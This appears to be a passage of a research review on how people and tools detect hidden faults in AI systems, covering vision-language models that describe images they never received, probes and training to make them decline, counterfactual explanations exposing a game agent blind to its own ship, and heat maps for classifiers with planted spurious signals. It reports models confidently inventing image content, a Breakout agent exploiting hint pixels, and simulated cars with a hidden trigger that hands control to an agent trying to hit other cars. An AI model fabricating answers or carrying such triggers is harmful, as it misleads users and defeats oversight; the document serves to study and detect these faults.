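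Some of the models' accuracy without images comes from patterns in the tests. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Other questions are much harder to answer from their text alone. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40 to 69% of a set of basic questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9% without it.

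Models can also neglect an image they were given. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested six systems on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. One answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer, these systems repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

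A user who judges a model by its answers could therefore go a long time without suspecting that it was given no image. The colour experiment left out the defective systems' correct answers.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Asadi and colleagues report that descriptions of missing images show "no noticeable differences" from descriptions of real ones, but this is their own impression from reading the replies. They print 20 examples of invented descriptions but report no test in which people judged both kinds of description without knowing which was which.

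The examples do contain one clue, which is that the models disagreed. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. A user who asked both would know that at least one was wrong.

Asking a single model repeatedly helps less. Miah and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer each question 11 times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This separated suitable from unsuitable images with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewording the question and checking whether the answer stayed the same scored 0.55.

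No study seems to have asked people to judge from a model's output whether it had been given the image. The closest is *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), which trained versions of GPT-2 to justify a correct answer to a question about a picture. One version received only the text, and the others also received information about the picture. Crowdworkers judged whether each explanation supported the answer, once with the picture hidden and once with it in view.

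These are the average shares of favourable judgments on VQA-E, a collection of fairly simple questions about photographs. The middle row shows the version that did best when the picture was visible.

| Source of the explanation | Picture hidden | Picture shown |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 68% | 47% |
| Model with picture information | 69% | 63% |
| Human-written reference | 64% | 67% |

Raters found explanations from the text-only model, which had not seen the image, about as convincing as the rest when the image was hidden from them too, but much less convincing when they could see it. On a harder dataset that requires inferring people's intentions, the text-only model's explanations scored lower than the human ones even with the image hidden, at 71% against 91%, and the gap widened to 53% against 87% when raters could see the image.

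These raters judged whether an explanation was convincing and were not asked whether the model had seen a picture. GPT-2 is also far weaker than the models in the 2026 studies. But the result suggests that people who can't check the image will struggle most. He et al. found that such people accepted most wrong answers even from a model that did have the image. A patient who can see her own brain scan but can't interpret it is in much the same position.

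### Looking for signs inside the model

The model's internal activity may reveal more than its text does. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cases where the model was given an image but may have ignored it.

They first asked each question twice, once with the image and once without. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in very similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when not given the image, had acknowledged that it could not answer. They discarded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

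A classifier trained on these labels might learn only that certain topics produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not. Each resulting pair had the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each conversation, and trained a probe to predict the label from that activity. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the words of the reply alone. On radiology questions, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The word-based classifier was right 62% and 59% of the time. Chance was 50%. On two other tests, the probe's accuracy ranged from 57% to 68%.

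So the internal activity contains some information that the words don't, though not enough for a reliable warning. A second kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, did far better on the radiology questions, at 96 to 97%. But the researchers had assigned the labels using the model's reply without the image, and the probe's input included the activity from that same reply. The probe may only have detected whether that reply was a refusal.

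The labels are also only an indirect measure of what the researchers wanted to know. A model might use an X-ray to reach the same answer it would have guessed without it, and the method would still label that answer mirage-like.

A confident tone was only a weak clue to mirage behaviour. Before the researchers restricted the data to matched pairs, Ovis's mirage-like replies to radiology questions expressed uncertainty less often than its other replies, by 23 percentage points. The gap fell to 8 points in the matched pairs, so much of it probably came from differences between the questions.

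Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that, and in the other, it works out the answer from the question alone. Their evidence is that probes worked best on the radiology questions, whose wording gives little help.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer A from a question Q and an image V. They show that the best possible model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best one that uses them by exactly

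H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, so I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If a model can mostly guess the answers from the questions, I is small, and training does little to discourage the model from ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't taught how to handle them.

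Their remedy has two stages. In the first, they train the component that passes image information to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than it matches four others. In the second, they give the model each question four times: with the right image, a black one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from a different field. The model learns to answer when given the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

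They applied this to ten models in 15 training runs. On new questions, the share of invalid images that led to mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives averages over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column is calculated with the d′ formula from signal detection, counting the absence of a mirage as a hit and a refusal on a valid image as a false alarm.

| Image | Mirages before → after | d′ before → after |
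|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% → 0.4% | 1.3 → 3.7 |
| Wrong, different field | 23.7% → 3.5% | 2.7 → 2.9 |
| Wrong, same field | 37.5% → 24.4% | 2.3 → 1.7 |

Refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, and ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs. They reached 44% in one run with another model. The model became much better at telling black images from valid ones. For wrong images from the same field, mirages seem to have fallen more because the model declined more readily than because it got better at detecting the mismatch. The d′ values are rough, though, because a reply that correctly described a wrong image also counted as mirage-free.

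The model had to learn to handle each kind of invalid input separately. In a smaller experiment, training on valid and black images eliminated mirages for black images but left the mirage rate at 92% for wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images hardly helped. A model that correctly reports a blank image may still confidently describe the wrong patient's X-ray.

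The mirage rates again come from an AI judge, but this time the researchers checked it against people. Two annotators labelled 420 replies, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge caught 96% of the replies that people labelled as mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags, so the true rates are probably lower. Replies about wrong images from the same field were hard to judge even for people looking for mirages. The first two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of these replies, compared with 13 of 140 about black images.

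A separate filter that blocked images poorly matched to the question reduced mirages about as much as the training did, with a similar increase in refusals. However, the trained model correctly answered 45% of questions about valid images, compared with 38% when the filter was used.

After training, the model explains a refusal by saying either that the image is blank or that it doesn't show what the question asks about, but users can't take this diagnosis at face value. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may refuse often because it tends to refuse whatever the image shows, and that only its refusal rate on real images can reveal this. Ahmed and colleagues also found that their trained model refused more often as they blurred valid images, with refusals rising from 29% to 63% in one run, so a user who gets a refusal may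 have sent the right image slightly out of focus.

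## A game-playing agent that cannot see its own ship

In the experiments on missing images, people could read what the defective model wrote, but a program that plays a video game shows only its moves, which can look normal even if the program lacks something basic. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, hid a program's own ship from it and tested whether altered pictures of the game helped people find the defect. With one kind of picture, 60% of participants correctly identified the defect. This result is much better than that of the colour-removal experiment, where explanations raised people's opinion of the missing ability.

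The agent plays Space Invaders, in which the player moves a green ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters under three barriers and exchanges fire with approaching aliens. It uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step it receives the current picture of the game, called the state, and computes a probability for each possible action.

An early version of the work, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), used an ordinary agent with no planted defect. The researchers asked 30 people to rate their understanding of the agent before and after seeing the altered pictures. The ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7, which could easily be chance (p = 0.098). Even a clear rise would have shown only that people felt they understood the agent better,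 and the researchers acknowledged that an objective measure would be better. They had considered asking people to predict the agent's next move, but earlier research had found this very hard because agents can play well in ways that make little sense to humans.

### Choosing what to hide

The planted defect had to be one that participants couldn't find by watching the agent play, and several candidates didn't qualify. With half the screen hidden, the agent played only in the visible half. With the bullets hidden, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Olson and colleagues could not train an agent to play well with the aliens hidden. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent eventually learned where they were.

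The agent that could not see its ship was harder to train and needed 160 million game steps, but its average score ended up almost equal to the normal agent's, and people could not pick it out by watching. It may have inferred roughly where the ship was from the ship's bullets, which were still visible.

### How the altered pictures are made

A counterfactual state is a counterfactual explanation in the form of a game picture, changed as little as possible from the original. If the agent moved left, for example, the picture is meant to show what would have made it move right.

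The agent has two parts. The first, A, turns a picture s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the second, π, turns z into action probabilities. Olson and colleagues left the trained agent as it was and trained several other networks around it:

1. An encoder E compresses the picture into 16 numbers. Another network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from them, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. Ideally, E(s) keeps only the parts of the picture that have no bearing on the action.
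2. A generator redraws the picture from E(s) and the action probabilities. Since E(s) lacks whatever bears on the action, the generator has to fill that in from the probabilities.
3. A third pair of networks, E_w and D_w, translates z into a point z_w in a smoother space and back again. Small movements in this space correspond to internal states that the agent might really have.

To make a counterfactual for a new action a′, the software starts from the point for the current picture and looks for a point z_w that minimises

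‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′)).

The first term keeps the new point close to the old one, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. The generator then draws the counterfactual from the new action probabilities and the original E(s). A third picture highlights the differences in blue.

This procedure explains why the ship never moves in the flawed agent's counterfactuals. A normal agent's choice depends on where its ship is, so the encoder has to remove the ship's position from E(s), and the generator redraws the ship to suit the new action. The flawed agent can't see the ship, so the ship's position is little help in predicting the action and can stay in E(s). Since E(s) is the same for both pictures, the ship stays where it was. Someone who looks at several of these pictures may notice that other objects change and the ship never does.

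For comparison, the researchers used a simpler method called nearest neighbour. It searches 25 million stored moments of the agent's play for those in which the agent took a different action, and picks the one with the most similar z. The result is always a real picture from the game, but it can differ from the original in many ways, such as showing extra aliens or a restarted game.

This method is misleading with the flawed agent. Because z contains little or no information about the ship, the search does not constrain where the ship appears in the picture it finds. The ship often moved in these pictures, and the blue highlights drew attention to it, as if its position had affected the agent's choice.

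### What the participants did

Sixty people took part at Oregon State University, 30 for each kind of counterfactual. None were experts in machine learning. They played Space Invaders for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent playing a complete game. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors and asked which one, with "can't tell" as a third option. They also asked what that agent could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

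After a tutorial, participants looked at 20 explanations, ten from each agent, in random order. They did not know which agent each one came from. For each, they ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Participants then learned which explanations came from which agent, saw a chart of how often they had ticked each object for each agent, and answered the original two questions again.

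| Participants (of 30 per group) | Generated counterfactuals, before → after | Nearest neighbour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 → 27 | 19 → 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 → 2 | 9 → 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 → 1 | 2 → 7 |
| Named the ship as what it couldn't see | 0 → 18 | 0 → 5 |

Generated counterfactuals raised the share of participants who correctly identified the flawed agent from 57% to 90%, and the share who named its specific flaw from 0 to 60%. With nearest-neighbour pictures, the share who identified the agent fell from 63% to 47%, and the share who named the flaw rose from 0 to 17%. Someone who guessed both answers would be right 12.5% of the time, so the nearest-neighbour group did little better than chance.

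But if participants had been guessing after the videos, seven or eight of the 60 should have named the ship, and nobody did. Perhaps it seemed absurd that an agent could play so well without seeing its own ship. The generated counterfactuals then led 18 people to an answer that everyone had passed over, which is more impressive than the comparison with 12.5% suggests.

The real game pictures confused people, even though they looked more realistic than the generated ones. In a separate study, 30 people rated the real pictures 4.97 out of 6 for realism and the generated ones 4.00. Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. Everyone said the explanations were useful, including the group that got worse. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) found a similar problem with written explanations of an agent's behaviour. People either did not notice invented facts or did not rate an explanation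 as less helpful because of them.

### Checking the statistics

The paper reports that both kinds of counterfactual made participants significantly better at identifying the flawed agent, with p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0009, but its table shows that the nearest-neighbour group got worse. Treating the "before" counts as fixed and testing how far the counts for all three answers moved from them reproduces both p-values. For the nearest-neighbour group, most of that movement is the rise in "can't tell" answers from 2 to 7, so the test detected an increase in uncertainty, which the paper reported as an improvement.

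The paper gives a p-value of 10⁻⁹ for the rise from 17 to 27 correct answers, but an ordinary two-by-two test gives about 0.004. That test assumes that the two sets of answers came from different people, when they came from the same people. A paired test would be more appropriate. Its result depends on how many people switched in each direction, which the table doesn't show, but every possible combination gives a p-value between about 0.002 and 0.02. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper claims.

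The comparison between the two groups after they saw the explanations is more convincing. The group shown the generated counterfactuals made 27 correct identifications and 18 correct diagnoses, compared with 14 and 5 in the other group. The same kind of test gives p-values below 0.001 for both differences.

### How much the explanations contributed

No group watched more video without counterfactuals and then answered the questions again. Some people might have improved on a second attempt anyway, after more time to think about the game. The nearest-neighbour group got worse on its second attempt, but its misleading pictures could have cancelled out such a gain. The study therefore shows that generated counterfactuals are better than nearest-neighbour ones, but not how much better they are than no counterfactuals.

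Participants may have relied heavily on the chart to reach their diagnosis. They didn't know which agent each of the 20 explanations came from, so they couldn't form a view of either agent until the chart sorted their answers by agent. A person could have ticked whatever had changed in each picture, without forming any theory, and then read the diagnosis off the chart. One participant wrote that the bar graph had influenced the decision the most. The chart can't have been enough by itself, because the nearest-neighbour group had it too.

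Other research from the same university suggests that organising people's observations helps them find faults. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapted the after-action review, which the military uses to work out what happened in a mission and why. According to AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), participants who used the adapted review found far more bugs, and did so more consistently. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling what they see may help people think beyond individual bugs. The ticking and tallying in the Space Invaders study could have had a similar effect.

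The study also gave participants a lot of help with the diagnosis. They knew that exactly one agent had faulty sensors, and they chose from four objects, one of which was the answer. The tutorial's example from the game mentioned that the ship had moved, which may have taught people to watch the ship. Nobody saw two normal agents, so the study can't show how often people would report blindness in an agent with working sensors. Olson and colleagues wanted a tool for people deciding whether to accept a new agent, who wouldn't know in advance that anything was wrong.

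For the flawed agent, the researchers also doubled the usual weight on removing action-related information from E(s) so that the counterfactuals would change more visibly. This probably made the motionless ship stand out more. A user could do the same with an unfamiliar agent, but using different settings makes the two agents harder to compare fairly.

### Pictures that usually failed to change the action

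A counterfactual state is supposed to show a situation in which the agent would act differently. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, tested this by feeding the pictures back to the agents. Pictures from the 2021 method produced the intended action only 17% of the time with the same flawed agent and 18% with the normal agent. The game has six actions, so picking one at random would do about as well.

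The test may have been somewhat harsh, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how things are moving, and Huber and colleagues gave them the same picture four times. But their own method did much better on the same test, at 53% for the flawed agent and 70% for the normal one. It works like software that turns photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Each action has its own set of pictures, and a generator learns to convert a picture from one set into one that would belong to another.

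So most of the 2021 explanations were probably unfaithful as counterfactuals, but people still found the defect with them. The ship stayed still in these explanations because the agent's choices did not depend on it, and that part was accurate. In the examples Huber and colleagues published, neither method moves the ship for the flawed agent, and both sometimes move it for the normal one. They expect their method to be about as good as the 2021 method for finding this defect, but did not test that on people.

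They also point out that the Space Invaders task was fairly simple, since people only had to notice which object never changed. This method can detect blindness to one object, but it wouldn't reveal that an agent sees everything and responds badly to some of it. It also can't distinguish an object the agent cannot see from one it sees but has no use for.

For a harder test, Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, none of them defective. One earned the most for eating ghosts that had turned blue, one earned points only for eating the power pills that turn ghosts blue, and one earned a point for every step it survived. Online participants saw five situations per agent and picked the objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy, scoring one point for each agent they got right.

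| Group | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| 2021 method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 |

Unlike the 2021 study, this study had a separate no-explanation group, and counterfactuals still helped. However, the groups started with 30 people each, and people could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactuals. That rule could remove careless people only from the two groups that had counterfactuals. It doesn't explain the whole result, because the third group would still have averaged about 1.27 if all seven excluded people had scored zero.

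Participants who saw counterfactuals understood the agents better, but they were not significantly better at choosing which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. To choose well, they needed to understand both the game and the agents. The agent that survived by far the longest also had the lowest score, which many people wouldn't expect. Participants who saw no counterfactuals understood the agents least but were at least as satisfied as the others.

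### Other hidden faults in agents

People can also detect when an agent relies on information it shouldn't use. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed an expert player's next move. A control agent got random hints. The researchers made heat maps by blurring one small area of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed.

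Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without heat maps and then with them. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the heat maps, 67.7% said the cheating agent relied mainly on the hint pixels, so at least three students recognized this without judging the control agent's strategy more robust.

This study has the same before-and-after weakness as the Space Invaders one, but its task was easier in one way because the heat map highlighted the fault. A missing ability shows up only as something that never changes. It is also harder to know whether someone has read a heat map correctly when nobody planted the fault. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers interpret such maps of game-playing agents and found that the researchers' conclusions were often subjective and impossible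 to falsify.

Extra video can reveal some faults if people can choose what they watch. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) built simulated cars that drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane with another car in a certain position. A second agent then took over and, in one version, tried to hit other cars. Eight participants could request clips of particular situations, and five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. All had taken at least one AI course.

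In the first task, all eight people who could request clips picked the right trigger from a list of four. In the second, they proposed a trigger themselves and checked it. Six of the eight changed their minds after watching more clips, and four of those ended up with a better answer. Three of the five people with preselected clips abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. The groups were small, and a researcher sat with participants and encouraged them to think aloud. Video could also help here because the fault changed how the car drove, while the agent that couldn't see its ship looked normal.

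*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) also had a separate no-explanation group. The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world that never varied, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed or wasted time. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. Participants then chose which of four objects was affected and which of four things had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

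People with the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for people without them, and they took about as long. But the researchers had changed the world rather than the agent, and participants could often find the change by comparing two pictures. In the scenario closest to diagnosing a defect in the agent, the missing object wasn't needed for the coffee, so people had to accept that the agent depended on something irrelevant. Only 27% did so with the generated pictures, and 3% without them.

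## Dog-breed and X-ray classifiers with planted faults

The game-playing agent lacked information it needed. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, can instead have the whole picture but rely on a part that is irrelevant to the task. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Such a classifier can give correct answers as long as the tokens keep matching the diagnoses.

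Julius Adebayo of MIT led two studies in which researchers planted faults in classifiers and asked people whether they would recommend the models. The first, from 2020, is mostly remembered for its finding that people judge a model by its predictions and pay little attention to heat maps. The second, from 2022, tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspects.

### Five dog classifiers

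For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to tell ten breeds of dog apart. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. Participants judged a sound model and four faulty set-ups:

| Fault | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every breed in front of its own scene in the training pictures, such as beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow |
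| Wrong labels | Shuffled the breed names of all the training pictures |
| Reset weights | Replaced the last layer of a trained network with random numbers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave a sound model breeds that it had not learned, so every possible answer was wrong |

Each page of the survey showed photographs of four breeds, with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map. A Gradient map shows how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Participants rated whether they would recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and explained why.

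They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs, and the reason they gave was nearly always the predictions. This is sensible, because anyone who can recognise a pug needs no heat map to see that "Chihuahua" is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues say themselves that the result might be a consequence of the task, and that people may behave differently with material they know nothing about. (A later study used abstract animals, which nobody knows in advance.)

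The heat maps also gave little sign of some of these faults. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after swapping 10% of the labels. They compared its heat map for a mislabelled training picture with the map for the same picture from a network that had learned the correct label. On a scale where identical images score 1, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. Participants who relied on the predictions instead of the heat maps were therefore using the better evidence.

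### The fault that predictions did not give away

The spurious background is the most interesting of the four faults because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures. The predictions were presumably mostly right, so participants had to find the fault without relying on wrong predictions.

The heat maps could in principle show that a network relied on backgrounds. The researchers had also trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. When shown only the background, it predicted the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared its heat maps for complete pictures with reference maps that put all the weight on the background. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 heat-map methods.

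Participants in the dog study did react to this. For each kind of heat map, most of them gave as their reason that it had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. These were their average ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |
| Difference | 1.53 | 1.79 | −0.24 |

Two of the three kinds of heat map seem to have helped people judge the model with the spurious background. With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the sound model at least 1.5 points higher than the faulty one, but with Integrated Gradients they rated the faulty one slightly higher. The paper's summary, that people fail to identify defective models with heat maps and rely on predictions instead, therefore fits the other three faults much better than this one, although Adebayo and colleagues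 correctly stress that some participants still recommended this model and that people did not reject it as convincingly as the other defective models.

The study had no group without explanations, so how much the explanations helped is unknown. Participants also saw the altered photographs, and someone who noticed that the beagles were always in a canyon could have become suspicious without a heat map. Choosing the reason "it did not highlight what I expected" is also not a diagnosis, because a participant could choose it without working out that the model was recognising the scenery.

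### Simulated users

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* tests whether an explanation contains the information people need by replacing human participants with simulated users. These are machine-learning models that receive what a participant would see and learn from labeled examples to answer the same question. If a simulated user fails even after training on many examples, people will probably fail too. If it succeeds, the information is there, although people may not be able to use it.

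The researchers tested simulated users on the dog classifiers with wrong labels. Users given the photograph and the model's prediction were right more than 95% of the time about whether the classifier was faulty. Those given the photograph and a heat map were right 50 to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This supports the explanation above, that people relied on predictions because the heat maps contained very little information about this fault. The researchers could not repeat the test with the spurious backgrounds because the code to recreate them wasn't available.

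A second test in the same paper had the opposite result. It used models that predict whether someone has a high income. For some of the models, the researchers had replaced the ages of many high earners with the average age, 38, as can happen when a program fills in missing values. The simulated and human users had to say whether a model had this bug. They saw either the model's predictions for 1,000 people or explanations of those predictions, which score how much each attribute, such as age or education, contributed. The human participants were online workers, 20 in each group.

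| What users saw | Simulated users correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 100% | 67% |
| Scores from a generalised additive model | 100% | 64% |
| LIME scores | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

This study did have a no-explanation group, and two of the three kinds of explanation clearly helped people. Participants saw the explanations as scatter plots of age against its contribution, so they could look for an odd pattern at a single age. A simulated user was right only 63% of the time with SHAP scores for one person, but 84% with ten people and almost 100% with a hundred. The dog study showed people a few pictures at a time, which may have been too few for some faults.

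But both kinds of user had practised. Before the real test, the online workers judged 15 models and found out which of their judgements were right, so they could have learned what this particular bug looks like. Somebody who receives a new model from a supplier has had no such practice and doesn't know which bug to look for.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined whether explanations can reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. Earlier successes with explanations, such as the discovery that a wolf classifier relied on snow, had mostly involved signals that the researchers already suspected.

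The researchers worked with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The networks sorted the hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, from infancy to the end of puberty. In each training set, they added a signal to every picture of one class. They used three signals, each in a separate model: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the blur is hard to notice.

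They checked each model by adding the signal to pictures and counting the switched predictions, a share they call the spurious score. If c is the signal, j is the class that goes with it, and f(x) is the class that the model predicts for picture x, then

score = P( f(x with c added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

The condition at the end leaves out pictures the model already puts in class j, since they cannot switch to it. Suppose a model puts 1,000 untagged X-rays in stages other than "before puberty". If the tag moves 900 of them to "before puberty", the score is 0.90, which is above the 0.85 needed to count as faulty. Sound models had to score below 0.1. The study therefore compares models that depend heavily on a signal with models that hardly respond to it, though a real model could easily fall in between.

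### Three measures of a heat map

The researchers then measured how useful heat maps would be in three situations. In each, they used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare two maps, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

1. Known signal: they took the faulty model's map for a tagged X-ray and compared it with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
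2. Unknown signal: they compared the faulty model's map for an untagged X-ray with a sound model's map for the same X-ray. A high score is bad, because a user who looks at the faulty model's maps would see nothing unusual.
3. False alarm: they compared the two models' maps for a tagged X-ray. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model would look as if it relied on the tag. In a second version, they compared the sound model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

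These results are for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. Guided Backprop, the fourth method, traces the output back through the network but keeps only the positive contributions.

| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
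| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first column is encouraging. When the tag was in the picture, all four methods highlighted it reasonably well.

The last column makes those results much less encouraging, because the sound model's maps also resembled the map of the tag. For Gradient, the faulty model scored 0.65 and the sound model 0.56, a difference of only 0.09. The largest difference was 0.21, for Integrated Gradients. On the dog photographs, the differences ranged from −0.05 to 0.07, so the maps hardly distinguished a model that relied on the tag from one that ignored it. A user who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a sound model is faulty.

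One possible reason is that a tag stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heat maps may favour whatever is visually striking, whether or not the model needs it, and warns that tests with conspicuous inserted marks can make these methods look better than they are. The blur results support this worry. When the researchers used a blurred background as the signal in the hand X-rays, the known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. The maps failed to show the blur even though the model relied on it.

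The unknown-signal column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. Guided Backprop's score of 0.75 fits that conclusion, since it is about where their "high" similarity range begins. But the 2020 study had found that Guided Backprop's maps barely change when a network's upper layers are reset to random numbers, so its maps would probably look alike for almost any two models. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so their maps for the faulty model did look different from those for the sound model.

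That doesn't mean a user would notice anything. The engineer has only one model, so she can't compare its maps with those of a sound model. Two sound models can also give different maps just because their training started from different random numbers. To know whether 0.37 indicates a fault, we would need the similarity between two sound models, which the paper's tables don't include.

The measures also barely separated perfect heat maps from random ones in a test by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022). In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, they applied the measures to artificial heat maps on simple pictures of shapes. On the measure for a known signal, perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, the perfect and random maps differed by less than 0.01. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity close to zero for two random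 images. The two groups must have computed or scaled something differently, which is a reason to give small differences in these scores little weight.

### Why an unknown signal is hard to find

A heat map can only highlight what is in the picture. When a model that relies on a hospital tag receives an X-ray without one, it has to use whatever else it has learned about hands, so the map will highlight some part of the hand. A radiologist might find the choice of bones a little odd, but nothing on the map would suggest that the model relies on a tag.

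A signal can be "unknown" because the user doesn't suspect that tags matter, or because the pictures she inspects don't contain any. The unknown-signal measure addresses only the second case. In the 2020 dog study, participants had no warning, but every picture had a planted background, and most of them noticed that the heat maps looked wrong.

The difficulty a user faces depends on where her pictures come from. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often contain the same spurious signals as the training data, so accuracy stays high and doesn't reveal the fault. A heat map can at least highlight the tag in such data. With X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the tag, heat maps can't show it, but the model will probably start to make mistakes on children who have not reached puberty. A user who looks only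 at accuracy or only at heat maps may therefore miss the evidence.

Concept-based explanations have a similar limitation, because somebody has to choose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, the concept-based method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For the clinical concepts, a radiologist marked the regions of the hand that doctors examine to judge bone age. TCAV showed that the faulty model relied on the tag or the stripe pattern when the researchers added it as a further concept. With only the clinical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty model and a sound one, though this is only weak evidence that there is none. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

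A program can propose the concepts instead. The researchers tried one that cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a candidate. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) takes a similar approach to sound recordings. Software isolates the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, and audio-language models describe them. A language model then lists the recurring concepts, and a person can check the list for any that shouldn't matter. The user doesn't have to think of the signal herself, but she still has to recognise that it is spurious.

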